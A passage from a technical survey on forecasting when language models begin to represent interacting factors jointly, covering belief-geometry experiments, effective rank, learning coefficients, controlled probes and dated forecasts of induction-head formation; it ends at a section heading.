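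Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps. The error stopped falling, rose again and began to level off. A proposed explanation is that a finite network cannot represent the exact Bayesian belief, so it converges to something slightly different and passes close to the exact belief on the way. Farrugia-Roberts reached this explanation at about step 50 million and correctly predicted that the error would level off, one of the few real forecasts in this literature. The prediction was only qualitative, though, and the simplest version of the model does not fit the numbers. The result is a reason to avoid a threshold close to perfect recovery when forecasting joint representation, because the network might cross it and then cross back.

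A measure can also miss a weak interaction. The local learning coefficient measures how complex a solution is, and researchers estimate it from the loss around the current weights. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) splits the patterns in sequence data into modes of different strengths and shows that these estimates do not respond to modes below a certain strength. The correlations that token noise creates might well be that weak.

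### Hidden actions, mixed sources and ordinary text

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether dependent factors force a network to use more dimensions. They trained transformers on two interacting agents, each with five hidden states, and either showed the network both agents' actions or hid one agent's. They repeated this for five randomly drawn versions of the process. Their study is not an independent check, because two of its four authors also worked on the five-factor experiments and its code builds on the same implementation.

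| Share of variance | Both agents visible | First agent's actions hidden | Second agent's actions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 16 | 27 | 28 |
| 99% | 45 | 58 | 62 |

At the 95% cut-off, the network that saw less used more dimensions in all ten comparisons, by between 2 and 21. At 80% there was no reliable difference, so someone who had chosen that cut-off in advance would have concluded that hiding the actions had no effect. The number of dimensions a network uses is also a poor guide to the belief itself, because the exact belief needs 8 dimensions when both agents are visible and the networks used twice that many. The comparison is between finished networks, so it doesn't show when during training any expansion happened.

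Ehrlich and colleagues connected up to five agents in a ring, each passing its output to the next. When everything was visible, the transformers' representations stayed largely factored. With three or more agents, the effective dimension was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs about five agents would have needed 124 dimensions.

Counting dimensions does not always reveal whether a network represents dependent factors jointly or separately. Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, trained transformers on sequences that each came entirely from one of two Mess3 processes with different parameters. The network has to work out which source is active and which state that source is in. The correct belief multiplies the probability of each source by the probabilities of the states within it, so the values for a source's states shrink towards zero as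 that source becomes less likely. A linear readout recovered this belief with an R² of about 0.985 (1 would be perfect), against about 0.45 for an untrained network. The joint belief covers six states and needs five dimensions. Storing the probability of the source and a separate belief about the states within each source would also take five (one plus two plus two), so only the shape of the activations can distinguish the two representations. Ray and colleagues also report that the predicted shapes emerge most cleanly when the initial weights are small.

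All of these processes are artificial. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while nudging its activations along one of eight directions. A hidden variable chose the direction for each token, moving between neighbouring states on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text. A linear readout from this model recovered the correct belief about the hidden variable with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the variable jumped at random between the eight states. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from information about how the variable moves. With only one planted variable, there is no interaction to learn, but the method lets researchers check a model against a known answer in text that is close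 to real.

No one knows what existing language models do when factors depend on one another. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) introduces a way to search for belief-like shapes without specifying the factors in advance. On a toy process with five components and 432 tokens, the method found all five components, with a mean R² of 0.61. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, it produced 13 candidates. Five passed a test of whether position within the whole shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed. Levinson calls this result preliminary. Each candidate also concerns only one variable, such as grammatical person, so the results don't show whether the model represents any two variables jointly.

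### A proposed test across noise levels

The noisy-token experiment could become a real test of forecasting. What follows is a proposal, and its numbers are predictions, not results.

The first step is to calculate, for each ε, the difference in average loss between a predictor that uses the full joint belief and one that multiplies the separate beliefs together. This difference is the gain available from learning the correlations. The paper's formula for total correlation, which extends mutual information to several factors, can't replace this calculation because it measures the information lost from the belief, not the increase in next-token loss. One should also calculate the loss of the best possible predictor that sees only the separate beliefs. After a single token, for instance, those beliefs reveal which token arrived and therefore the whole joint belief, so a flexible enough readout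 would predict as well as one using the joint belief.

For the second token of a sequence, a rough version of this calculation fits on one line. The covariance between factors is proportional to ε(1 − ε), and the next token passes through the noisy channel too, which weakens the effect by another factor of 1 − ε. The gain is roughly proportional to the square of the result, ε²(1 − ε)⁴. If the wait follows the law for linear networks, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the gain:

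| Noise ε | Gain from correlations, relative to ε = 0.3 | Predicted wait, relative to ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 2.3 |

The gain is largest at ε = 1/3 and then declines, because very noisy tokens leave little to predict. Two hypotheses that agree at low noise therefore predict different results at high noise. If more noise means an earlier expansion, a network trained at ε = 0.7 should expand before one trained at ε = 0.3. If the available gain sets the time, the network trained at 0.7 should take more than twice as long to expand as the one trained at 0.3. The published experiments stop at ε = 0.5, where the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. A full calculation over all eight positions might move the peak, and should replace this table before anyone trains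 a network.

The same approximation predicts the order in which the network learns the correlations within each run. A genuine token changes the prediction for a Bloch Walk factor about twice as much as for a Mess3 factor. The network should therefore learn the correlation between the two Bloch Walk factors first. The six mixed pairs would take about twice as long and the three Mess3 pairs about four times as long. Testing this prediction does not require comparing runs with different amounts of noise.

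Onset should be the training step when a regression first recovers a given pair's covariance on new sequences better than it could from the separate beliefs. The threshold should also be well above the score for an untrained network. In addition to the 0.45 for mixed sources, Ehrlich and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.83 for both agents' beliefs before training in one set-up. Loss would be a useful second measure, since a network that beats every predictor based on separate beliefs must be using more than those beliefs. But Ehrlich and colleagues could estimate the lowest possible loss only to about 0.001 nats, ten times the gain calculated above for the second token. Comparing the network's probabilities with the exact ones for each sequence would remove much of that sampling error.

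The network should be at least 480 wide so that it has room for the joint belief. The experiment also needs a control in which noise corrupts each of the five symbols independently instead of the whole token. This makes the tokens just as unreliable but leaves the factors conditionally independent. If the effective dimension also expands in the control, something other than the correlations is causing the expansion.

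A forecaster would then measure the onset at two noise levels, such as 0.1 and 0.3, to set the unknown constant, and write down predictions for the other levels before training on them. It would be sensible to start with plain gradient descent from small weights, where the linear law is most likely to hold, and then repeat the runs with Adam. Shai and colleagues used Adam, which may bring the onset times closer together than predicted. Jerpelea's method could then extend the test to ordinary text by planting two variables that a reader cannot track separately. Each token in such text gives only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about a planted variable, so the correlation between two of them would probably take a long time to learn.

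## Choosing a signal to watch during training

To forecast when a network will begin to represent features jointly, one has to measure something while it trains. The loss is a poor choice, because learning a weak interaction barely lowers it. The main alternatives differ in what they measure and in what a forecaster needs before using them:

| Signal | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
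| Effective rank and eigenvalue decay | How evenly the activations vary across directions | About 10,000 unlabelled texts |
| Spectrum of weight changes | How many directions the weights have moved in | Two checkpoints and no texts |
| Local learning coefficient | How much the loss rises when the weights move slightly | Hundreds of extra gradient steps at each checkpoint |
| Linear probe | How well a simple readout recovers a chosen feature from the activations | Labelled texts and matched controls |
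| Progress measure | How much of a known circuit has formed | An explanation of how the network performs the task |

### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Effective dimension, as used so far, counts the directions that hold 95% of the variance. Effective rank, often called RankMe, summarises the same variances without a cut-off. One runs a set of texts through the network, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and divides the variance along each direction by the total. If the resulting shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective rank is

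exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 10, and a single direction gives 1.

Suppose the activations have variances of 81, 9 and 9 along three directions. Their shares of the total variance are 0.818, 0.091 and 0.091, the expression in brackets is 0.60, and the effective rank is 1.8. The second row of the table adds a weak fourth direction. The third row also doubles the activations along the strongest direction, which quadruples the variance along it.

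| Variances | Effective rank | Same formula applied to the square roots | Directions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81, 9, 9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 81, 9, 9, 1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 324, 9, 9, 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2 |

The new direction raises the effective rank by only 0.1, while growth in an old direction lowers it by 0.6. If both happen at once, the effective rank falls even though the network has gained a direction. Some researchers apply the formula to the square roots of the variances, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

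Eigenvalue decay describes how quickly the variances shrink from the strongest direction to the weakest. In language models, the variance of the i-th direction is roughly proportional to i^(−α). The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2, so a larger α means that the variance is more concentrated in a few directions. Unlike effective rank, α does not depend on the width of the network.

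### Rank falls, rises and falls again

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured both quantities at checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and of models with 1 and 7 billion from OLMo-2, another openly released family. They used the last layer's activations on 15,000 web texts. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

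| Phase | Effective rank | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly while the learning rate is still rising | Very little; the text they produce is repetitive |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Grows two- to threefold | Short phrases common in the training data |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions | To answer questions that depend on a longer context |

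Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, reports approximately when the first and third phases occur. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, effective rank fell by 50–75% within the first 64 to 128 of 143,000 training steps. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, it fell throughout steps 50,000 to 80,000.

Li and colleagues measured how much a model relied on short phrases by comparing it with a simple lookup program. The program finds the longest run of the most recent tokens that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of these runs were at most five tokens long. The Pythia models' agreement with the program rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both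 later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the agreement levelled off, and most of the gain came during the compression. If TriviaQA requires a model to combine information across the question, as Li and colleagues suggest, the models gained that ability while the effective rank was falling.

Li and colleagues used a simple model to show how a network can keep learning while its rank falls. They analysed a linear network trained with cross-entropy loss, with fewer dimensions than tokens and some tokens more common than others. The network first separates the common tokens, and its rank grows. By the time it learns to separate the rare ones, it has no spare dimensions. Because directions grow in proportion to their current size, the network encodes much of the new information in directions that are already strong, and its rank falls. When Li and colleagues made the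 tokens equally common, or gave the network enough dimensions, the rank rose and levelled off without falling.

The link between rank and ability is only a correlation. Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at between −0.62 and −0.89, but two quantities that both drift during a run will often correlate even if neither affects the other. A more direct experiment shows that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. Pythia-1B scored 0.838 on SciQ. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions in its activations, the score fell to 0.225, about chance for four answer choices. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, it scored 0.849, so a low-variance direction could matter to the model's answers.

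The three phases also don't follow a fixed schedule. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have begun another rise and fall late in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in another model, at different times in different layers. In one family of models, the rank also changed after the main training run, rising during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, and falling during reinforcement learning.

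### Other causes of a change in rank

Effective rank depends on the data used to measure it. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that when a language model was trained further on time series, such as sensor readings, its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to about 25. Its effective rank on time series fell only moderately. The texts used to monitor a feature should therefore be ones in which that feature varies, and they should stay the same throughout the run.

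Measuring changes in the weights avoids the need to choose texts. Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed the stable rank of the change in the weights, which requires only a matrix decomposition at each checkpoint. Barak and colleagues used an even simpler measure, the distance the weights had moved, to detect hidden progress on parity. However, such measures depend on the optimiser and other training settings as well as on what the network learns.

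In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly training settings affect the weights. They trained 108 small models and computed the effective rank of the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores. Larger batches raised the effective rank. Weakening weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, lowered it. Neither change consistently affected performance. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 on their scale.

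Earlier research had linked a collapse in this rank to small Pythia models getting worse late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues reproduced the fall in Pythia-14M, but a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model did not get worse even though its rank was much lower. Its rank had fallen gradually, while Pythia's fell abruptly, so they suggest that the speed of the change may matter more than the level of the rank. Anyone comparing ranks between runs should at least keep the batch size, weight decay and optimiser the same.

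### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It measures how quickly the region of nearby settings with loss within ε of the current loss shrinks as ε decreases. If halving a very small ε shrinks the region's volume by a factor of 2^λ, the coefficient is λ.

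For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Halving ε divides its length by √2, so λ is ½. If the loss is quadratic along k directions and flat along the rest, λ is k/2. A lower λ means the weights can change more freely without affecting the loss, which is one way to define a simple solution.

Researchers can't compute this volume directly in a real network. Instead, they take small, noisy gradient steps from the checkpoint, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to it, and average the rise in the loss. They multiply that average by a constant to get the estimate. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, acknowledge that this method assumes the checkpoint is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true value for a transformer is also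 unknown, so they trust which of two estimates is larger more than the values themselves.

Despite these problems, the coefficient has been useful for dividing training into stages. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used it to identify five stages in the training of a two-layer transformer with attention but no fully connected layers. The model learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer common sequences, then heads that attend to the previous token, then induction heads, and finally converged. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. Because the coefficient is a single number, it can show that the model has changed but not that it has formed an induction head.

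Wang and colleagues made the measure more specific by moving only one head's weights at a time, or by calculating the loss on only one type of text. Heads with similar functions had similar curves over training. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code and turned out to specialise in patterns of punctuation and special characters. A forecaster could likewise restrict the measurement to texts in which the correlation between factors A and B matters, but the correlation may still be too weak to affect the estimate, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* found for weak patterns in general.

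### Five signals and 120 onsets

Billa's study is the most direct test of whether such signals change before an ability appears. Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on three difficulty levels of eight tasks, including copying, reversing, sorting and multiplication. An ability's onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 10% and stayed above it for at least five checkpoints in a row. The 24 abilities in each of the five models gave 120 onsets, but Billa counts only about 40 as independent because levels of the same task are closely related.

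The models nearly always learned four of the tasks within 1,000 steps. The other four took much longer. At the middle level of difficulty, for example, sorting took 9,000 steps in the smallest model and 4,000 in the largest, and multiplication took at least 40,000 in every model. The table gives results for the smallest model.

| Signal | Cases in which it changed before the ability appeared | Seconds per checkpoint |
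|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of activations | 86% | 1 |
| Effective rank of gradients for single examples | about 62% | 85 |
| Effective rank of gradients for batches | about 50% | 15 |
| Largest curvatures of the loss | 17% | 30 |
| Local learning coefficient | 0% | 11 |

The signal that takes the least compute worked best, changing a median of about 700 steps before the ability did. The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as the ability in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. Billa suggests that the coefficient may give earlier warning when a model learns a single task.

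Effective rank did worse in larger models, where it led in 37.5% of cases at 7.4 million parameters and 25% at 25 million. Billa attributes this to the easy tasks, which larger models learn during the initial collapse, and reports that effective rank still led on 75% of hard tasks at both sizes. The 25% figure seems too low, though. Half of the tasks are hard, so leading on 75% of them should give at least 37.5% overall, unless Billa counted different cases for the two figures.

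The percentages are also weaker evidence about forecasting than they seem. Billa decided which signal came first by shifting one series of changes against the other until they matched best, which requires data from the whole run. The percentages also leave out false alarms, in which the rank changed but no ability followed.

Billa then tested whether effective rank could predict which ability would come first. For each pair of tasks, the prediction used the lowest rank that each task's activations reached early in training:

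| Pair of tasks | Correct order predicted |
|---|---|
| One easy and one hard | 88% |
| Both hard | 78% |
| Both easy | 27% |
| Order differs between model sizes | 26% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The good result in the first row is of little use because copying is obviously easier than multiplication. The last row matters most to a forecaster who wants to know what they can't tell from the task itself, and the method failed there.

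The lowest rank seems to reflect the structure of some tasks. For modular arithmetic, it averaged about 2.1 across the five sizes. A network can solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle, which needs two dimensions. But a forecaster cannot predict when the network will find a solution just from knowing how many dimensions it needs.

In Pythia, effective rank did not consistently change before a new ability appeared. Billa tested seven abilities, each with its own set of prompts. In the 160-million-parameter model, the rank changed after the ability appeared, and in the 410-million-parameter model the results were mixed. In the largest model, the rank showed no distinctive change around step 65,000, when the model is known to improve at arithmetic. Some of the sets had only 16 to 51 prompts, so the measurements were noisy. Billa's main explanation is that ordinary text does not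 divide into separate tasks as the synthetic data did. The same problem would affect features such as "the speaker is an AI" and "this is a test".

### Watching single attention heads

Measuring one part of a network may give a clearer signal than measuring a whole layer. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked individual attention heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three language models that use about a billion parameters per token. Xu gave the models sequences of random tokens in which a pair, X Y, appeared early and X appeared again at the end. At the second X, an induction head should attend to the earlier Y. For each head, Xu measured the effective rank of its output at the second X, and how much more it attended to Y than to other tokens. The table shows how the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B changed during training.

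| Training tokens (billions) | Effective rank of output | Attention to the correct token, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.54 | 27 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13 | 4 |
| 6.3 | 48 | 172 |
| 300 | 28 | 182 |

The rank rose at 0.54 billion tokens, and the head passed Xu's threshold of 50 for an induction head at 6.3 billion, about 12 times as many. But there was no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, so the head may have passed the threshold soon after 1.07 billion, at about twice as many tokens as when the rank rose. In all ten of the final induction heads that Xu examined, the rank rose one or two checkpoints before the head passed the threshold. In heads that attend to the previous token, the rank rose at the same checkpoint as the ability.

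A rise in rank is not enough to predict what a head will do. It also preceded the formation of heads that attend almost entirely to the first token, whatever the text. When Xu sorted heads by how high their effective rank had been over training, these and other general-purpose heads scored higher than the induction heads. The ten examples were all heads that became induction heads, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a rise leads to something else. Across 640 heads, the stable rank of a head's output weights had a correlation of 0.32 with the effective rank of its activations, but no measure of the weights predicted which heads would perform induction.

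Following a fixed head through training is also risky. The heads that first performed induction made up only part of the final set, and the two groups shared about a third of their combined members. One OLMoE head lost its induction pattern completely, but removing it at the end of training still reduced accuracy on the task by 3.1 percentage points. It had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in the same computation.

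### Why probes need controls

A forecaster can fit a linear probe, the same kind of readout that Shai and colleagues used to recover beliefs, to texts labelled for a feature they choose. Fitting the probe takes little computation, but the labels can be expensive, and the probe can score highly before the network has learned anything.

In an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a later model in the OLMo family. They drew a direction from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. They then scored how well this direction separated new prompts, using the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along it than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5. Scores near the start of training depended heavily on the test prompts:

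| Test prompts | Score near the start of training |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the original collections | about 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts in different words | about 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Harmful prompts against harmless edits of the same prompts | about 0.5 to 0.7 |

The untrained network could not have learned the concept of harm, but its activations depend on which tokens are in the prompt, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different vocabulary and formats. With the edited prompts, the score rose during training roughly as expected if the model were learning the concept. When Maruyama and Pace used paraphrases of the harmless edits, early scores went up again because the two groups now differed in style.

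They also chose which layer to probe by comparing layers in the finished model. That is reasonable for studying a completed run, but a forecaster doesn't have the finished model during training. The forecaster should either choose the layer in advance or probe every layer.

For an interaction, careful selection of texts can remove many of these cues. Suppose the texts are split equally among the four combinations of AI or human speaker and test or non-test. The probe has to separate texts with both features or neither from texts with only one. Words typical of tests are equally common on both sides, and so are words typical of AI speakers, so neither helps the probe. A factored representation, in which each feature adds its own fixed vector to the activations, does not help either. It places the four groups at the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight boundary separates one pair of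 opposite corners from the other. A score above chance would therefore be evidence that the activations combine the features.

An untrained network can still partly pass this test because its random nonlinear layers mix the two sets of words. One should therefore compare the probe's score with the scores it gets on the untrained network and on shuffled labels.

### Measures built from a known circuit

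When researchers understand how a network solves a task, they can measure how much of the solution is in place. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for modular addition, the remainder task that networks solve with waves of different frequencies. For inputs a and b and a wave of frequency w, one step of the solution uses the identity

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

In modular addition, the waves cos(wa) and cos(wb) each depend on one input number, while their product and cos(w(a + b)) depend on both. A progress measure can therefore separately track how strongly the activations vary with cos(wa) and cos(wb), which shows that the network represents each number, and how strongly they vary with cos(w(a + b)), which shows that it has combined them. A network usually relies on only a few frequencies w, and which ones may not be clear until training ends. If the divisor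 is 113, there are only 56 possible frequencies, so one can watch them all, but nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a hidden factor in ordinary text.

Modular addition is also a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates the final layer, or readout, from the rest of the network, which produces the representation. It measures the quality of the representation by its critical dimension, which is the number of random dimensions at which a linear classifier can separate the projected activations by class half the time. A better representation has a lower critical dimension because its classes remain separable in fewer dimensions.

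Chou and colleagues tested modular addition, parity and the composition of permutations. About 5% to 50% of the fall in critical dimension on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. On training examples, the range was about 20% to 80%. Meanwhile, the readout was learning in directions that suited the training examples much better than the test examples. So the representation improved gradually while test accuracy stayed flat, and a forecaster who watched only test accuracy would have dated the change too late.

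Comparing the network's accuracy with that of a newly fitted linear probe shows whether the representation or the readout is limiting performance. If the probe does much better, the representation contains information that the readout isn't using. This comparison also revealed a misleading case of grokking on handwritten digits, which earlier researchers had produced by using very large initial weights and only 1,000 training images. Before accuracy on new images rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the representation was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, the delay in accuracy on new images disappeared.

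### General and specific signals

Effective rank, weight spectra and the whole-network local learning coefficient apply to any network and need no labels, but a change in one of them could come from any feature, or from something else, such as a larger batch size. A progress measure tracks a particular computation, but someone must first discover how the network performs it, usually by reverse-engineering a trained model. Linear probes and the critical dimension fall between these extremes, since they require labels for the feature but no knowledge of the mechanism.

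The best main signal for a joint representation of A and B is probably a controlled probe for their interaction, measured at every checkpoint. A sharp change in a general signal may mark a period worth examining closely, so it can help researchers decide when to save extra checkpoints. If a smaller model has already learned the interaction, researchers can study how it computes the interaction and build a progress measure for the larger run. They should define that measure by the computation, such as which tokens a head attends to and what it adds to the prediction, because different heads may perform it in the larger model or at different points in training.

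## Making a dated forecast and scoring it

Induction heads are a good test case for forecasting when a network will learn to combine two computations. They depend on two attention steps, researchers know which step forms first, and a simple test shows when the ability appears. Several recent studies have used them to make dated forecasts and measure the errors.

### How an induction head combines two steps

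Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the activations at "Lovelace" also record that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose recorded predecessor is "Ada". "Lovelace" is at such a position, so the head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

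The previous-token head is the precursor to the induction head. The induction head computes an interaction because its attention depends on the product of two vectors, one for the current token and one for the recorded predecessor, and is high only when they match. But it does not encode a belief about hidden factors, so successfully forecasting an induction head is encouraging, although indirect, evidence about joint representations.

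In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) score heads much as Xu did, by how much they attend to the correct earlier token. They compute this induction score, which runs from 0 to 1, on a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice.

A forecast of induction covers only part of what a model learns from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 language models and found that few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples, depends mainly on a different kind of head. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving these other heads intact harmed few-shot learning about as little as disabling random heads. Many of the other heads had started out as induction heads, so induction may be a separate, earlier step towards few-shot learning.

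### A date from batch size and context length

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula that gives a date before training starts. If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the denominator is about 2.8 × 74 = 205 and the numerator is about 573,000, so U is about 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16,384 tokens, which makes 46 million tokens in all. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%.

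Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986, and adding model size did not improve the fit. When they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

A correlation this high can hide large errors when the dates span several orders of magnitude. For six settings, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the training from three different seeds (a seed sets the random starting weights and other random choices). The table compares the formula with the average onset:

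| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | −23% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | −2% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | −13% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | −37% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | +34% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | −5% |

Onsets for the same setting typically varied by only 2% to 16% between seeds, so most of the larger errors come from the formula rather than chance. The formula is least accurate at the longest context. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that long contexts may delay induction by making the right token harder to find, an effect the formula leaves out.

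The Pythia models used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, for which the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured induction scores in Pythia checkpoints and found 0.019 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 0.93 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion). The real onset therefore seems to have come later than the formula predicts, although the size of the gap depends on what counts as onset:

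| Study | Definition of onset |
|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | The first corner when three straight lines are fitted to the induction score, which is where the rise begins |
| Howe, in newly trained models | The first time that the model predicts repeated random text at least 2 nats better, at two evaluations in a row |
| Dong, discussed below | The point where the induction score first reaches 0.5, estimated between checkpoints |

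A straight line between Howe's two scores on a logarithmic time axis reaches 0.5 at about step 730, nearly twice the formula's figure of 390. The rise starts before the score reaches 0.5, but the score was only 0.019 at step 512, so even the start probably came after step 390. This is disappointing for the formula because Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit it.

The choice of measure matters even within one study. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted their equation to models' accuracy at completing a repeated pair of tokens. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, that version gives about 9,200 updates instead of 2,800.

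The formula also assumes that induction heads will form, which depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. With natural text, more repetition made the induction score rise faster without clearly changing when the rise began. So a forecaster may need separate calculations for whether an ability will appear and when.

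No one has such a formula for a joint representation. The same method could produce one if researchers measured when the representation first appears in a few dozen small models with different settings. But the formula could not use anything that happens during training, so it would give the same date for every run with the same settings.

### Forecasts for individual runs

Howe forecast when induction would appear in individual runs by watching for a precursor, a previous-token head in the first layer. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, trained on an artificial language with frequent repetitions. Howe raised an alarm when a previous-token head reached a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the runs reached it in nearly the same order as their alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977.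 The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training steps up to onset.

Howe then turned the alarm into a forecast with an error margin. In 15 of the runs, Howe measured how far each onset fell from the point 975 steps after the alarm, and used those errors to set an interval meant to contain 90% of onsets. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the onset in all 15 remaining runs. This is a real improvement on forecasting the same step for every run, but that simpler method would also have done fairly well. Always forecasting step 6,525, the midpoint of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

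Howe then fixed the rules before testing them on new kinds of runs. Each test also included negative runs, in which induction could not form because the data contained no repetition or the network had only one layer.

| What changed | Onsets inside the interval | False alarms in negative runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
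| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

These results are good, but the samples are small. An interval that contains only 74% of onsets would still score 10 out of 10 about one time in twenty, and one that contains 55% would score 5 out of 5 about as often.

### Why the loss gives so little warning

Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, and chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best possible chance. Its ranking of the runs had the same correlation as the precursor's, 0.977, but its median lead time was 50 steps. In the worst case it went off 25 steps after the onset.

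Rank correlation does not measure how early an alarm is. Suppose three runs reach induction at steps 5,700, 6,400 and 7,300. Alarms at 5,650, 6,350 and 7,250 give 50 steps of warning, and alarms at 4,725, 5,425 and 6,325 give 975, but both sets put the runs in the right order. The loss falls sharply because the induction head has started to work, so a threshold on the loss detects the onset while it is happening. The previous-token head forms earlier, before the model can copy anything.

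Early signs in the model's behaviour predicted the onset no better. Copying improved slightly before the sudden rise, but the timing of this improvement had a correlation of only −0.03 with that of the onset.

### When the precursor is useful for something else

In the first artificial language, a previous-token head was useful only for induction, so it never formed in the runs without repetition. Howe then built a "trap" language in which the previous token also helped predict the next token directly. In this language, the head formed whether or not induction was possible, and the alarm went off in all 10 negative runs.

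To fix this, Howe required two signals at the same evaluation: a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. In the trap language, the copying signal alone had also misfired in 2 of the 10 runs where induction did form. The combined signal gave no false alarms, ranked the 10 onsets in the correct order and provided a median of 1,900 steps of warning.

Joint representations probably resemble the trap language more than the first language. Representing the speaker helps a model predict text, and so does representing the setting, whether or not the model ever learns how the two are related. A forecaster who treats separate representations of A and B as the precursor of a joint one should therefore expect many false alarms. They would need a further sign that the network has started to combine the two, such as a small but repeatable rise in the score of a controlled probe for the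 interaction.

### From a fixed delay to a fixed fraction

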